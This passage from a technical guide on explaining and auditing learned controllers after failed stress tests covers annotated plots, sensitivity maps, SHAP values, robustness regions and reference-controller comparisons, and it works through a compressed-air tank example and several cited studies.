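Tapley and colleagues demonstrate the toolkit on a publicly available policy for a simple lunar-landing game. In one cluster of final steps, images show the craft hitting the ground hard. The network predicted a low return and the reward was low, so they call this an expected failure. In another cluster, the network predicted a high return, but the reward was low because the craft had drifted off the screen. They call this an unexpected failure. An auditor should probably worry more about this second kind, because an alarm based on the network's predictions would not have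 gone off.

The demonstration covers a single game, and its clusters describe the policy in general, so they can't explain why a particular run broke a particular pass rule. The averages are also ambiguous, because low confidence in an action can mean too little training, a difficult situation, or one where the action makes no difference. Tapley and colleagues checked their interpretations by looking at images of the states, which is easy in a game but harder in a chemical plant.

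Development of MITRE's *ARLIN* (2023) seems to have stopped early. When a software index last copied the code repository's details in April 2025, the repository had not changed since February 2024. Later tools have the same aim. *xSRL*, for example, combines explanations of single decisions with explanations of the whole policy. It also examines how decisions change under adversarial conditions, so that developers can find and patch weaknesses.

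### The tracks of an annotated plot

A time-series plot stays much closer to the individual verdict. It has time along the bottom and a set of curves, or tracks, above it. For a stress test, seven tracks cover most of what a reader needs:

| Track | Where it comes from | In the failed tank run |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | Scenario | Demand, constant at 8 |
| True state | Simulator | Pressure, falling from 7.00 to 5.95 bar |
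| Measured state | Sensor | The same curve, 0.3 bar higher |
| Action | Controller | Air supply, rising from 3.8 to 8.0 |
| Actuator limits | Plant data | Lines at 0 and 12 |
| Limit in the pass rule | Pass rule | Line at 6.0 bar |
| Margin over time | True state minus limit | Falling from +1.00 to −0.05 bar |

Signals are easier to compare when they share an axis. Plotting the true and measured pressures on one axis with the 6.0 bar limit shows that the two pressures are 0.3 bar apart from the start and that only the true pressure crosses the limit, at minute 6. Plotting demand and air supply together on another axis shows that the compressor supplies less than the factory uses the whole time the pressure is falling.

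The true state is available only because the tank is simulated. On a real machine, the tester would need a second, independently calibrated gauge. Without one, the plot of this run would show no violation.

### Marks that a rule can place

Marks draw attention to particular moments. A program can place the most useful ones with fixed rules:

| Mark | Rule | In the failed tank run |
|---|---|---|
| Fault onset | The time in the scenario's schedule | Minute 0 |
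| First violation | First sample with the true pressure below 6.0 | Minute 6 |
| Least margin | Sample with the smallest margin, or the earliest of several equal ones | Minute 20, −0.05 bar |
| Actuator saturation | Every sample with the action at a limit | None |

The smallest margin here is at the final sample, so a reader should ask what would have happened if the test had continued. Very little would have changed, because the pressure has almost settled. The smallest margin in the five-minute version is also at the final sample, and there a reader who asks the same question will find the problem with the pass.

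Even simple rules need exact wording. At full precision, the tank's pressure is still falling very slightly at minute 20. If the program rounds to three decimal places, all the values from minute 15 onwards are equal, and the mark for least margin moves to minute 15.

Pass rules with deadlines are harder to mark. Caldas and colleagues, for example, require the car to start braking within 0.5 seconds whenever the time to a collision drops below 2.5 seconds. If the car never brakes, the violation could begin when the time drops below 2.5 seconds or when the half-second runs out. A plot should mark both moments, since the first shows what triggered the requirement and the second shows when the car had definitely broken it.

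Programs can also suggest which part of a requirement a run broke. Boufaied and colleagues catalogued 34 possible causes of violation, each with a matching diagnosis. For example, a satellite signal was supposed to contain a spike less than 90 degrees high and less than half a second wide, but its two spikes were 153.5 and 203.5 degrees high and lasted 1.8 and 4.2 seconds. A diagnosis that lists these values saves the engineer from looking for them. If a cause from the catalogue applies to a trace, the trace provably violates the requirement, though the catalogue doesn't cover every possible cause. On the satellite data, the tool finished within a minute for about 84 per cent of the combinations of trace and requirement, and it returned a diagnosis for nearly all of those. These figures don't measure how often a diagnosis would help engineers.

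Caldas and colleagues' program, which needs no catalogue, makes small changes to the requirement and checks which altered versions the same trace would satisfy. In the lane example, the original requirement applied while the other car's sideways position was below 3.5 m. If that limit is lowered to 2.8 m, the run passes, so the violation must have happened while the other car was beyond 2.8 m. After many such changes, the program summarizes the results in a decision tree. The altered requirements serve only to locate the problem. The diagnosis agreed with that of experts in 29 of 34 experiments, but these covered only 17 combinations of trace and requirement. Some searches may also take very long or find nothing in the time allowed.

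### Marks that need judgement

Caldas and colleagues point out that engineers would also like to know when a violation became inevitable. The trace alone can't show this, because it depends on what else could have happened. In the tank, the compressor supplied 7.67 at minute 5. A supply of 7.69 would have kept the pressure above the limit for another minute, and the compressor could have delivered 12, so a different controller could still have prevented the failure. With this controller, the outcome was settled at minute 0, because nothing in the run is random. An analyst who wants to mark the "point of no return" has to state whether she means for this controller or for any controller, and use a model of the plant to find it.

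Dividing a run into phases also takes judgement. Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, do this for a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. In one run, they treat getting past an obstacle and then turning back towards the target as separate phases, and fit a set of if-then rules to the controller's behaviour in each. While the robot is passing the obstacle, its turning depends about equally on the directions of the obstacle and the target, with scores of 0.074 and 0.071. Afterwards the score for the obstacle's direction drops to 0.001, and the distance to the target matters most. A single average over the run would have hidden this change.

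Yin and colleagues divide the run into phases according to how the robot avoids obstacles, but they give no rule that would lead another analyst to the same boundary. This makes the result partly circular, because an obstacle is likely to matter in a part of the run that was selected because the robot swerves around it. A fixed rule could end the phase once the distance to the nearest obstacle has grown for a full second. Every analyst would then get the same boundary, though it might sometimes fall in an odd place.

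Written notes need similar care. Yin and colleagues imagine an engineer who sees the robot complete a run successfully but turn sharply away from the direct path. The path and the wheel commands don't show why. The researchers say the robot turns harder the more directly an obstacle lies ahead, but the rules they fitted only partly support this. When the target is roughly straight ahead, the turning strength is 0.340 with the obstacle also straight ahead but 0.360 with it further to the side. A note reading "turned because of the obstacle" would make the behaviour sound more regular than it was.

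### Order and timing, but not cause

A plot of the failed tank run shows the order and timing of events. The sensor error was present before the pressure fell, the pressure crossed the limit at minute 6, and the compressor never reached its maximum. The last point rules out the explanation that the compressor was too small for this demand.

The plot can't establish that the sensor error caused the failure. Each of the following changes, made alone, turns the fail into a pass:

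| Change to the test | Margin (bar) |
|---|---|
| Remove the sensor error | +0.25 |
| Lower the demand from 8 to 7 | +0.20 |
| Double the controller's response to each bar of error | +0.325 |

The original plot fits an explanation that blames the sensor, the demand or the controller equally well. Reruns are needed to show that all three matter, and even they don't settle which one to call the cause. Most engineers would name the sensor, because they regard a demand of 8 as normal and a wrong reading as a fault. If the factory's sensors are often 0.3 bar out, it makes more sense to blame a controller that can't cope with them. Captions should therefore say things like "the pressure fell below the limit six minutes after the fault began" and leave out "because of the fault" unless a rerun supports it.

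### Disturbance plots in PC-Gym

*PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) provides simulated chemical processes for testing learned controllers and tools for plotting the results. In one test, a controller has to hold a reactor at 340 K by adjusting the temperature of its cooling water. A third of the way through, the temperature of the material flowing in rises from 350 to 363 K, and later it returns to 350 K. The plots show the reactor temperature, the disturbance and the controller's action, as well as the results of an idealized controller with perfect foresight. A reader can see that two learned controllers, trained with the algorithms SAC and DDPG, both stay off target throughout, and that the SAC controller reacts more aggressively when the disturbance arrives.

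The benchmark's standard plots serve to compare training algorithms. They show the median of many runs as a solid line and the range from lowest to highest as a shaded band. The median at one moment can come from a different run than the median at the next, so the line may not match any single run. Each verdict is about one run, so the plot an auditor sees should show that run's trace.

Summaries can also make a rare failure hard to see. In another PC-Gym test, the reactor had to stay between 321 and 327 K. Bloor and colleagues report a violation rate of 0.0003 for a controller penalized for leaving this range and 0.0727 for one without the penalty. They define the rate as the share of runs with a violation, but their plot covers 50 runs, so one failed run would give a rate of 0.02. The lower figure would fit a violation in one time step out of 3,000, the total for 50 runs of 60 steps. If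 they counted steps this way, one run in 50 broke the limit, and an auditor with a hard limit would want to see that run's plot.

### Fixing the plotting rules before the test

An accurate plot can still mislead through its axis range or time window. On a plot 10 cm high with an axis from 0 to 12 bar, the tank's pressure ends 0.4 mm below the limit, and most readers would miss it. With an axis from 5.9 to 6.1 bar, the same shortfall takes up 2.5 cm and looks severe. A plot that ends at minute 5 leaves out the violation, while one that starts at minute 10 shows an almost flat line below the limit, without showing how the pressure got there.

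A plot of a long trace can hide a short violation. A satellite trace of 438,224 records on a screen 2,000 pixels wide has about 219 records for each column of pixels. If the program draws only one record per column, a violation that lasts for a single record will almost certainly disappear. Drawing the lowest and highest values in each column avoids this.

The choice of scenario can reverse a comparison between controllers. In the PC-Gym reactor test, Bloor and colleagues measured how far each learned controller fell short of the idealized one. Over ten disturbances from the range used in training, the average shortfall was 77 for SAC and 139 for DDPG. When the inflow was 375 K, just above that range, the SAC controller overreacted and the reactor temperature spiked. Its shortfall was 525, compared with 408 for DDPG. An accurate report could make either controller look better by plotting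 only one of these tests.

Bezold and colleagues plot their compressed-air controller running on a "representative day" of factory data, and the pressure stays within its 8 bar limit. A typical day is a sensible choice for showing ordinary operation, but an auditor can learn little from it about stress, because it wouldn't include a failed sensor or extreme demand.

The remedy is to settle the plotting rules before anyone sees the results. For the tank, the rules could set the pressure axis at 5 to 8 bar and require every plot to show the whole run. A close-up could cover three minutes on either side of the first violation, or of the point with the smallest margin if the controller passes. The smallest margin should appear as a number next to its mark, so that nobody has to judge it by eye. If a report has space for only a few plots, it could show the run with the smallest margin in each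 group of scenarios and put the others in an appendix.

Fixed rules won't suit every failure. A pressure that drops to 4 bar would fall outside the tank's axis range, so the rules need to specify when the axis may expand. An analyst may also need an unplanned plot. She can add it with a note that she chose it after seeing the result, so readers can treat it with more caution than the standard plots.

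## Local sensitivity maps and whether they are faithful

An annotated plot of the failed tank run shows what the compressor did each minute, but not what the controller was responding to. This is obvious when the only input is a pressure gauge, but a controller with ten inputs could have acted on any of them, and an auditor may suspect that it relied on a faulty sensor or on the clock. A local sensitivity map helps her find out by showing, for each moment of the run, how much a slight change in each input would have changed the action.

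### Derivatives and finite differences

For a policy $\pi$ with inputs $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the local sensitivity to input $j$ in state $s$ is the partial derivative

$$g_j(s) = \frac{\partial \pi(s)}{\partial s_j}$$

The tank controller sets $u = 5 + 4\,(7 - y)$, so its sensitivity to the measured pressure $y$ is −4, meaning it supplies 4 units less air for each extra bar on the gauge. For a neural network, standard software uses automatic differentiation to calculate all the derivatives in one pass back through the layers. A controller with several actions needs a separate map for each action.

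Automatic differentiation requires the network's weights, which a supplier may refuse to hand over. The auditor can then estimate each derivative from outside by moving one input a small step $h$ in both directions:

$$g_j(s) \approx \frac{\pi(s + h\,e_j) - \pi(s - h\,e_j)}{2h}$$

Here $e_j$ means that only input $j$ changes. With the gauge at 7.3 bar and a step of 0.01, the tank controller's actions are 3.76 and 3.84, and dividing the difference of −0.08 by 0.02 gives −4. Ten inputs and a trace of 1,000 steps would take 20,000 queries to the controller, which is little work for a small network. But the auditor must be able to choose the controller's inputs, so a recorded trace is not enough. If the controller has a memory, she must also restore it before every query to its state at that point in the trace.

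### Scaling and layout

Raw derivatives depend on the input's units. A sensitivity of −4 per bar is −0.00004 per pascal, so an input in pascals would look irrelevant next to one in bar. The usual remedy is to multiply each derivative by the range over which its input varies. If the pressure normally varies by 1 bar, it scores −4. With the gauge's full range of 10 bar, it would score −40, although the pressure never moves that far. Since the choice of range can change which input ranks highest, the tester should fix the ranges before the test, along with the plotting rules.

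The most useful layout for a single verdict has a row for each input and a column for each time step, with colour showing the size and sign of the sensitivity. If the map sits under the annotated plot and shares its time axis, a reader can see which inputs the controller was sensitive to when the pressure crossed the limit. The failed tank run produces one row of uniform colour. A policy that had learned to speed up the compressor at minute 3 regardless of the pressure would produce a bright cell in the clock row near minute 3.

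Another layout shows the action itself across a grid of two inputs, with the other inputs held fixed. Plateaus and sudden jumps are easy to see. Because the grid also covers states that the run never reached, it is better for studying the policy than for explaining one verdict. A controller with ten inputs has 45 possible pairs, and someone has to choose fixed values for the other eight inputs.

### SHAP values

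A derivative describes small changes around the current state. SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, starts from the difference between the current action and an average action and divides it among the inputs. The method comes from game theory. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can form a majority, so all three have the same Shapley value, one third. In general, player $i$ receives

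$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr)$$

where $F$ is the set of all players and $v(C)$ is what the group $C$ achieves without the others. The formula averages what player $i$ adds over every order in which the players could join. For a controller, the players are the inputs, and $v(C)$ is the expected action when only the inputs in $C$ are known. SHAP fills in the unknown inputs with values from a background set of states.

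The tank shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose the background readings average 7 bar and never push the compressor to its limits, so that the average action is 5:

| Sensor reading (bar) | Air supplied | Local sensitivity | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.30 (minute 0 of the failed run) | 3.8 | −4 | −1.2 |
| 7.00 | 5.0 | −4 | 0 |
| 6.25 (minute 20) | 8.0 | −4 | +3.0 |
| 5.00 | 12.0 | 0 | +7.0 |

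At 7 bar the SHAP value is zero, although the controller is as responsive to the gauge as before. At 5 bar the compressor is at its limit, so a small change in the reading makes no difference, yet the low reading accounts for all 7 units above the average. SHAP values also depend on the background set. If the background readings had averaged 6.25 bar, the value at minute 20 would have been zero.

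Related inputs cause a further difficulty because KernelSHAP, a popular version of the method, fills in the unknown inputs as if they were independent of the known ones. In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) compared it with causal SHAP, in which the analyst specifies which inputs influence which others. Their controller has eight inputs and moves a robot arm that turns a lever. At one moment when the arm was pushing the lever, KernelSHAP gave more weight to the distances between the gripper and the lever, while causal SHAP gave more to the arm's joint angles, which largely determine those distances.

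Remman and colleagues prefer causal SHAP because its explanations agree better with human intuition, but this agreement doesn't show that the explanations are faithful. KernelSHAP is arguably closer to what the network computes, since it doesn't credit an input with effects that arise in the robot arm rather than in the network. Causal SHAP also depends on the analyst's assumptions. The software required the researchers to assume that the joints influence the gripper's opening, which they did not necessarily believe.

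### How far an action stays the same

Derivatives are of little use for a controller that chooses among a few separate actions, because a small change in an input usually doesn't change the choice. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) instead measures how far the state can change before the action does. The user describes the state as a list of variables. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in the numerical variables, plus 1 for each categorical variable that differs.

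The program starts from the state in question, checks every state one step away, and continues outwards from those where the controller chooses the same action. The connected set of states it finds is the "robustness region". The nearest states with a different action mark where the decision changes. The program queries the controller itself at every state, so it does not approximate the policy.

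In a simple taxi game, the region for a fully trained agent picking up a passenger contained only 3 states, which differed only in the destination. When the same agent was driving south to reach a passenger, the region contained 125 states. Both sizes make sense, because picking up the passenger is right in only one place, while driving south is right in many. A half-trained agent that drove away from the passenger had a region of 1 state, and an untrained agent that drove into a wall had a region of 9. An auditor therefore can't judge an agent by the size of the region and has to look at which states it contains.

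For the tank, such a region would add information where the derivative is zero. With the gauge at 5.00 bar, the compressor stays at its maximum until the reading rises to 5.25, so the reading must rise by 0.25 bar before it affects the compressor again. However, STACHE handles only discrete states and actions, so she would have to round the readings first, which affects the result. Some states in a region may also be unreachable for the plant. For large regions, Elashkin and Grumberg use a version of the method that stops once it has found the nearest states with a different action.

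### The compressed-air study

Bezold and colleagues applied most of these techniques to one industrial controller. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train it to run three 30 kW compressors at a toolmaker's factory. Two of the compressors have variable speed and one has fixed speed. The controller's inputs are the pressure, the current level of each compressor, and a forecast of demand one, three or five five-second steps ahead. They also trained a single-compressor version for comparison. The simulator used data from about two weeks of factory measurements.

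In input perturbation tests, the researchers held the pressure at one of five values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar and raised the forecast from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. The output rose smoothly with one compressor, but with three it rose in jumps as more compressors switched on, much as in ordinary compressor scheduling. The tests support the claim that the policy behaves sensibly near the upper pressure limit of 8 bar, but they don't cover the low pressure that made the tank fail its test.

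Bezold and colleagues computed gradients at 800 random states and averaged the absolute sensitivity to each input. Every version of the controller was most sensitive to pressure, followed by the first forecast value, and was only slightly sensitive to the compressor levels. Absolute values drop the sign, so a controller that supplied more air as the pressure rose could score the same as a correct one. The random sample may also include few states like those in a stress test.

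The SHAP analysis, which used 1,024 background states and 120 test states, restores the sign of each input's effect. In nine selected cases, low pressure pushed the output up and high pressure pushed it down. SHAP mostly agreed with the gradients on which inputs matter, but in the version with three compressors and three forecast steps, it ranked the level of the first compressor above the first forecast value, while the gradients ranked them the other way round. The SHAP values explain the sum of all the compressor settings, so an input that only shifts work from one compressor to another would score close to zero.

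The researchers also plotted SHAP values over time for two sequences. In one, the demand varied while the pressure stayed constant, and in the other, the pressure followed a preset wave. They call these closed-loop trajectories, but the compressors had no effect on the pressure in either, so there was no feedback. An auditor would learn more from the same plot for an actual stress-test trace. The network also has a memory component, so its actions can depend on earlier inputs, and a gradient for the current input leaves out that dependence.

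In simulation, the learned controller used roughly 4 per cent less energy than the installed one on a representative day of factory demand, mainly because it kept the average pressure lower. Bezold and colleagues leave tests over more days and conditions to later work. The saving and the explanations are separate results, since a policy could respond plausibly to pressure and forecasts and still save nothing, or save energy by running the pressure too low. The reward formula in their paper penalizes only pressure above the reference value.

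### Removing inputs from a building's battery controller

Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, reject SHAP for learned controllers as "unstable and inconsistent". They argue that such policies depend on sequences of states and actions rather than on separate contributions from each input, but they report no test of this. The argument seems too broad, because a policy without memory computes each output from its current inputs alone, and SHAP can divide that output among them. The objection is more convincing against using SHAP values for single outputs to explain the result of a whole run.

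Their own controllers charge and discharge the battery of an office building with solar panels. To find out which inputs matter, the researchers removed one input at a time, retrained the controller and compared the profits. The best controller earned about €568 more than the existing control on the test data. Without the battery's charge level, the retrained version lost €294. Without the electricity price it earned €31, without humidity €33, and without current demand €591.

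Humidity is unlikely to matter as much to a battery as the price of electricity. A controller trained with another algorithm did better without humidity as an input, and the results include no repeated training runs, so chance may explain part of the pattern. Retraining also produces a new controller, so the comparison shows whether an input helps in learning the task, but an auditor wants to know whether the controller under test uses that input.

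### Sensitivity of the action and of the verdict

The inputs that most affect a controller's action may not be the conditions that determined the verdict. The tank controller's action changes by −4 per bar of measured pressure and doesn't change with demand, because demand isn't one of its inputs. But in the failed run, demand mattered more than the sensor error.

To see why, consider where the pressure settles. It stops falling when supply equals demand, that is, when $5 + 4\,(7 - x - b) = d$, where $x$ is the true pressure, $b$ the sensor error and $d$ the demand. Solving for $x$ and subtracting the limit of 6 bar gives the long-run margin:

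$$\text{margin} = 1 - b - \frac{d - 5}{4}$$

The controller starts with 1 bar to spare. A demand of 8 uses up 0.75 bar and the sensor error another 0.30 bar, which leaves −0.05 bar.

| | Change in action per unit | Change in margin per unit | Margin used in the failed run (bar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | −4 | −1 | 0.30 |
| Demand | 0 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

At this demand, the verdict flips at an error of 0.25 bar. Away from that point, a small change in the error doesn't change the verdict, so the verdict's derivative is zero almost everywhere. The margin is the better quantity to differentiate. An auditor can estimate the margin's sensitivity to the error with the same finite-difference formula, but each estimate takes two complete simulations instead of two queries to the controller. For example, errors of 0.29 and 0.31 bar give margins of −0.04 and −0.06, so the sensitivity is −1.

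Doubling the action's sensitivity turned the failed run into a pass, because demand then used up only 0.375 bar of the margin, so high sensitivity is not a fault in itself. But if the response were stronger than −20, each correction would overshoot by more than the gap it was meant to close, and the pressure would oscillate. The sensitivity map can't show that threshold, because it depends on the tank as well as the controller.

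The map can also read zero when the danger is greatest. The compressor reaches its maximum when the reading falls to 5.25 bar. Below that, a small change in the reading doesn't change the air supply, so a map of the supply reads zero. With a working sensor and a demand of 13, the pressure falls below the 6 bar limit at minute 2, and the map reads zero from minute 5 while the tank keeps emptying. A reader could take this to mean that the controller has stopped responding to pressure. The map should therefore mark saturated moments in a separate colour, and where possible the tester should also map the action the policy requested before the compressor limited it.

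Beechey and colleagues make a similar distinction for SHAP, separating an agent's behaviour from its outcomes and from predictions of those outcomes. They argue that earlier work with Shapley values often mixed these up and never explained outcomes. Their framework does explain outcomes, but it divides them only among the features that the agent observes, so demand in the tank would still get no share.

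A simulated delivery drone gives a less artificial example. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, had it fly around an obstacle in increasing wind:

| Wind (m/s) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The drone carries a laser rangefinder, satellite positioning and motion sensors, none of which measures wind directly. A map of its inputs would therefore have no row for wind, which accounted for most of the failures. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe in wind of up to 4.5 m/s, but that conclusion also depends on the pass rule. Even without wind, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 m, and those flights counted as successes because it didn't crash. The researchers also warn that such tests show only correlations between conditions and failures, and may miss rare cases.

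### Atari games and the case against saliency maps

Doubts about sensitivity maps in reinforcement learning go back to video games, where the inputs are the pixels on the screen. Researchers marked the pixels that most affected an agent's choice and used the resulting saliency map to explain how the agent played. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment to support them.

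Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations by changing the games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the map highlighted the area around a tunnel through the wall. A popular explanation was that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the wall sideways. Instead, it faded when the wall moved left and grew stronger when the wall moved right.

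In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency maps as the player's figure. The researchers altered the score in four ways, which harmed the agent's play to different degrees but hardly changed the maps. Enemies had also seemed brighter when they were close to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed at most a weak relationship between brightness and distance, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their brightness. The paper concludes that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't establish them.

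The Breakout result refutes what people had inferred from the map, but it doesn't show that the map misrepresented the network, which may respond differently to a tunnel on the left than to one on the right. Part of the criticism also applies less to industrial controllers, because their inputs are named quantities such as pressure, so nobody has to guess what a bright patch of pixels represents.

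It is still easy to infer too much from a sensitivity map. Bezold and colleagues, for example, conclude from the forecast's strong influence that their controller anticipates demand. An auditor could test this claim by supplying a false forecast and checking whether the compressors prepare for the predicted demand.

Later work has not removed the doubts. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps for such agents as mainly an exploratory tool, and tries to make them more quantitative. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP values for 116 internal features of a language model with the measured effects of changing those features directly. The correlation was about 0.26 for the size of the effect. It was close to zero for the direction, while the weights of a simple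 linear model reached 0.41. Language models differ too much from compressor controllers for these figures to carry over, but an error in direction would be serious in a controller, because it would confuse supplying more air with supplying less.

### Checks on a map

A map that describes the policy should change when the policy does. A tester can replace the trained weights with random ones and compute the map again. If the new map looks much the same, it mostly reflects the inputs or the mapping method. Saulières reports this check on several saliency methods for reinforcement learning. All of them depended on the trained weights, though Noise Sensitivity did so only slightly.

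Bezold and colleagues ran something similar when they applied SHAP to a controller after only five rounds of training. SHAP ranked the level of the first compressor above the pressure. They call this ranking incorrect and conclude that SHAP values mean something only once the controller has learned plausible behaviour. But the ranking may have accurately described a bad controller, which is what an auditor hopes to detect, so she shouldn't dismiss a map because it looks implausible. Checking that a map changes with the weights proves fairly little, since a map with every sign reversed would also pass.

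Varying the step size $h$ tests the estimate of the derivative. With the tank's gauge at 5.30 bar, steps of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 bar give sensitivities of −4, −3 and −2.2. They differ because the larger steps reach into the range where the compressor is at its limit. With a fixed-speed compressor, at the point where it switches from 0 to 1, a step of 0.1 gives 5 and a step of 0.01 gives 50, and the estimate keeps growing as the step shrinks. If the estimates vary like this in either case, an auditor should look at the action over a wider range instead of relying on one number. If they agree, the derivative is probably right for small changes, but it may not predict the effect of a large one, such as a gauge stuck at zero.

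Automatic differentiation needs a similar check if it runs on a copy of the system. Kong and Fresca (2026), in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, train controllers for fluid flows with learned models that stand in for a computationally demanding simulator. They compare each model's derivatives with finite differences from the simulator before using them, with pass marks set in advance. One model predicted the quantity to be controlled with a correlation of 0.9996, but the correlation for its derivatives was only 0.459.

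These derivatives describe how actions affect the flow, not how inputs affect actions. Still, the result is a warning to an auditor who trains a copy of a closed controller to differentiate it, because the copy could match nearly every action and have the wrong sensitivities. Kong and Fresca found that the step size didn't change any of their decisions, but where they measured did matter, since one model passed at a fixed action and failed around the actions that the finished controller used. For a stress test, the auditor should therefore check the derivatives at states from the trace.

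The most direct way to check a map is to change an input in the simulator, rerun the test and compare the change in the action with the map's prediction. If the tank's gauge reads 0.1 bar higher at minute 0 only, the air supply drops by 0.4, as the map predicts, and after a minute the pressure is 0.04 bar lower than it would have been. The controller then corrects the difference, which shrinks by 40 per cent every minute and is negligible by minute 20. If the gauge reads 0.1 bar higher throughout, the margin falls by 0.1 bar. The sensitivity of the action is −4 in both cases, so explaining the verdict still requires a rerun, even if the map passes this check.

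Changing one input at a time can also miss a dependence. Suppose a controller has two gauges and uses the higher reading. A small change in the lower reading doesn't affect the output, so both the map and the intervention suggest that the lower gauge is irrelevant. But if the higher gauge fails and reads zero, the controller will depend entirely on the other one. Testing combinations of inputs would reveal this, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and the network's response means little for those that never occur in the plant. Atrey and colleagues raise the same objection to blurring or masking parts of a game screen.

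Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that nobody can verify an explanation without independent knowledge of how the system works. They therefore rebuilt the Atari 2600 console as a differentiable program. Its memory and screen exactly match those of XITARI, an existing Atari emulator, in all 64 games they tried. Researchers can now compare a sensitivity map with the known workings of the machine. But the console's yes/no decisions have no useful derivative, so the program replaces them with smooth switches when it calculates gradients. The resulting gradient depends on how steep the switch is. At the same input, it is about 0.9 for a moderately steep switch and 0.13 for a very steep one. The published demonstration is also only qualitative, and it covers the console, not a trained player.

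An auditor can easily do a similar check by running her mapping program on a controller whose formula she knows. For the tank, it should return −4 for the gauge, and zero for the air supply once the compressor is at its limit. Any other result means the program or its settings are wrong. A correct result shows that the program works on a simple formula, but it is weaker evidence that the program will work on a network with thousands of weights.

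## Comparing the controller's actions with a reference

A sensitivity map shows which inputs a controller responds to, but an auditor also wants to know whether the response was good. She can judge it against a reference controller, a known controller that is often the one already installed. She can ask three questions, which have to be answered separately: what the reference would have done in each recorded state, whether it would have passed the same test, and whether taking its action at some moment would have changed the verdict.

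Suppose the factory with the compressed-air tank has a simple controller that reads a demand meter as well as the pressure gauge:

$$u = d + 4\,(7 - y)$$

The reference controller replaces the air the factory draws off and corrects for the pressure error. The learned controller in the failed run has no demand meter and uses a fixed 5 in place of the demand $d$.

### The reference's action in each recorded state

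For a matched-state comparison, a program feeds each row of the trace to the reference and records the action it returns. This requires no new simulation. In the tank, the reference's action exceeds the learned controller's by $d - 5$, where $d$ is the demand. With a demand of 8, the difference is 3 units at every minute. The reference returns 6.8 at the start and 11 at minute 20, while the learned controller returns 3.8 and 8. The auditor may conclude that the learned controller acts as if demand were always 5.

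The auditor cannot conclude that this gap explains the verdict, because without the sensor error the learned controller passes by 0.25 bar even though the gap is still 3 units every minute. The size of the gap is also a poor guide to its effect. A shortfall of 3 units a minute would lower the pressure by 6 bar over 20 minutes if its effect simply added up, but the learned controller supplies more air as the pressure falls, so the loss levels off at 0.75 bar. In a machine that amplifies small errors, a much smaller gap could have a larger effect.

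Self-driving car researchers know this problem well. In open-loop evaluation, they compare a system's planned path with what a human driver did in the same recorded situation. In closed-loop evaluation, the system drives in a simulator, where its actions affect the situations it faces next. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that the two kinds of score rank driving systems differently on nuPlan, a standard benchmark. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), says this is partly because the two methods test the system in different states. It adds that open-loop scores often penalize valid alternatives to the recorded driver's choice.

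A matched-state comparison may also put the reference in states it would never have reached itself. When the tank's reference runs the scenario, the gauge never reads below 7 bar. In the recorded run, the gauge reads below 7 bar from minute 1 onwards, so the reference would not have reached 20 of the 21 recorded states. This isn't a problem here, because the formula has no memory and gives a sensible action at any reading.

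A matched-state comparison can mislead when the reference has memory. The classical rule for a feedback loop, for example, responds to accumulated error as well as current error. Suppose the reference were $5 + 4\,(7-y)$ plus 0.5 units for every bar of error in each earlier minute. Given the recorded readings, it would keep accumulating error that its actions could not correct, and by minute 20 it would command 14.2 units, more than the compressor can deliver. In its own run, it would command about 8.1 units at minute 20 and pass by 0.07 bar. The gap at the end of the matched-state comparison would therefore reveal almost nothing about how this reference controller behaves.

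Trained references have a similar weakness. *LaWanle* points out that a policy trained to copy human drivers compounds its errors once it leaves the situations those drivers were in. In an unfamiliar state, the action it chooses may be no better than the one under review.

A partial remedy is to let each controller lead in turn, because the leading one determines which states the comparison covers. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) run one agent and check which action a second would take in every state. Where the two disagree, the second agent takes control for a set number of steps before the program returns it to the first agent's path. Amitai and Amir then swap the agents' roles. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same branching procedure to collect disagreements.

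If the reference controlled the tank during the comparison, the gap would still be 3 units, but the pressure would stay at 6.70 bar or above. Running a learned controller in shadow mode beside the installed one has the same limitation. Engineers can see how the actions differ, but not what states the plant would have reached under the learned controller.

### Rerunning the scenario under the reference

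In a rerun, the reference replaces the controller from the first minute, with the same starting state, disturbance schedule and random key. The tank then passes by 0.70 bar. The pressure still settles 0.3 bar below its target because the reference also relies on the faulty gauge.

The auditor may conclude from this that the test was passable with this compressor and gauge, so a developer can no longer claim that no controller could have held the pressure. However, the rerun doesn't identify the action that went wrong, because the two runs differ from minute 1 and each controller responds to a different pressure after that.

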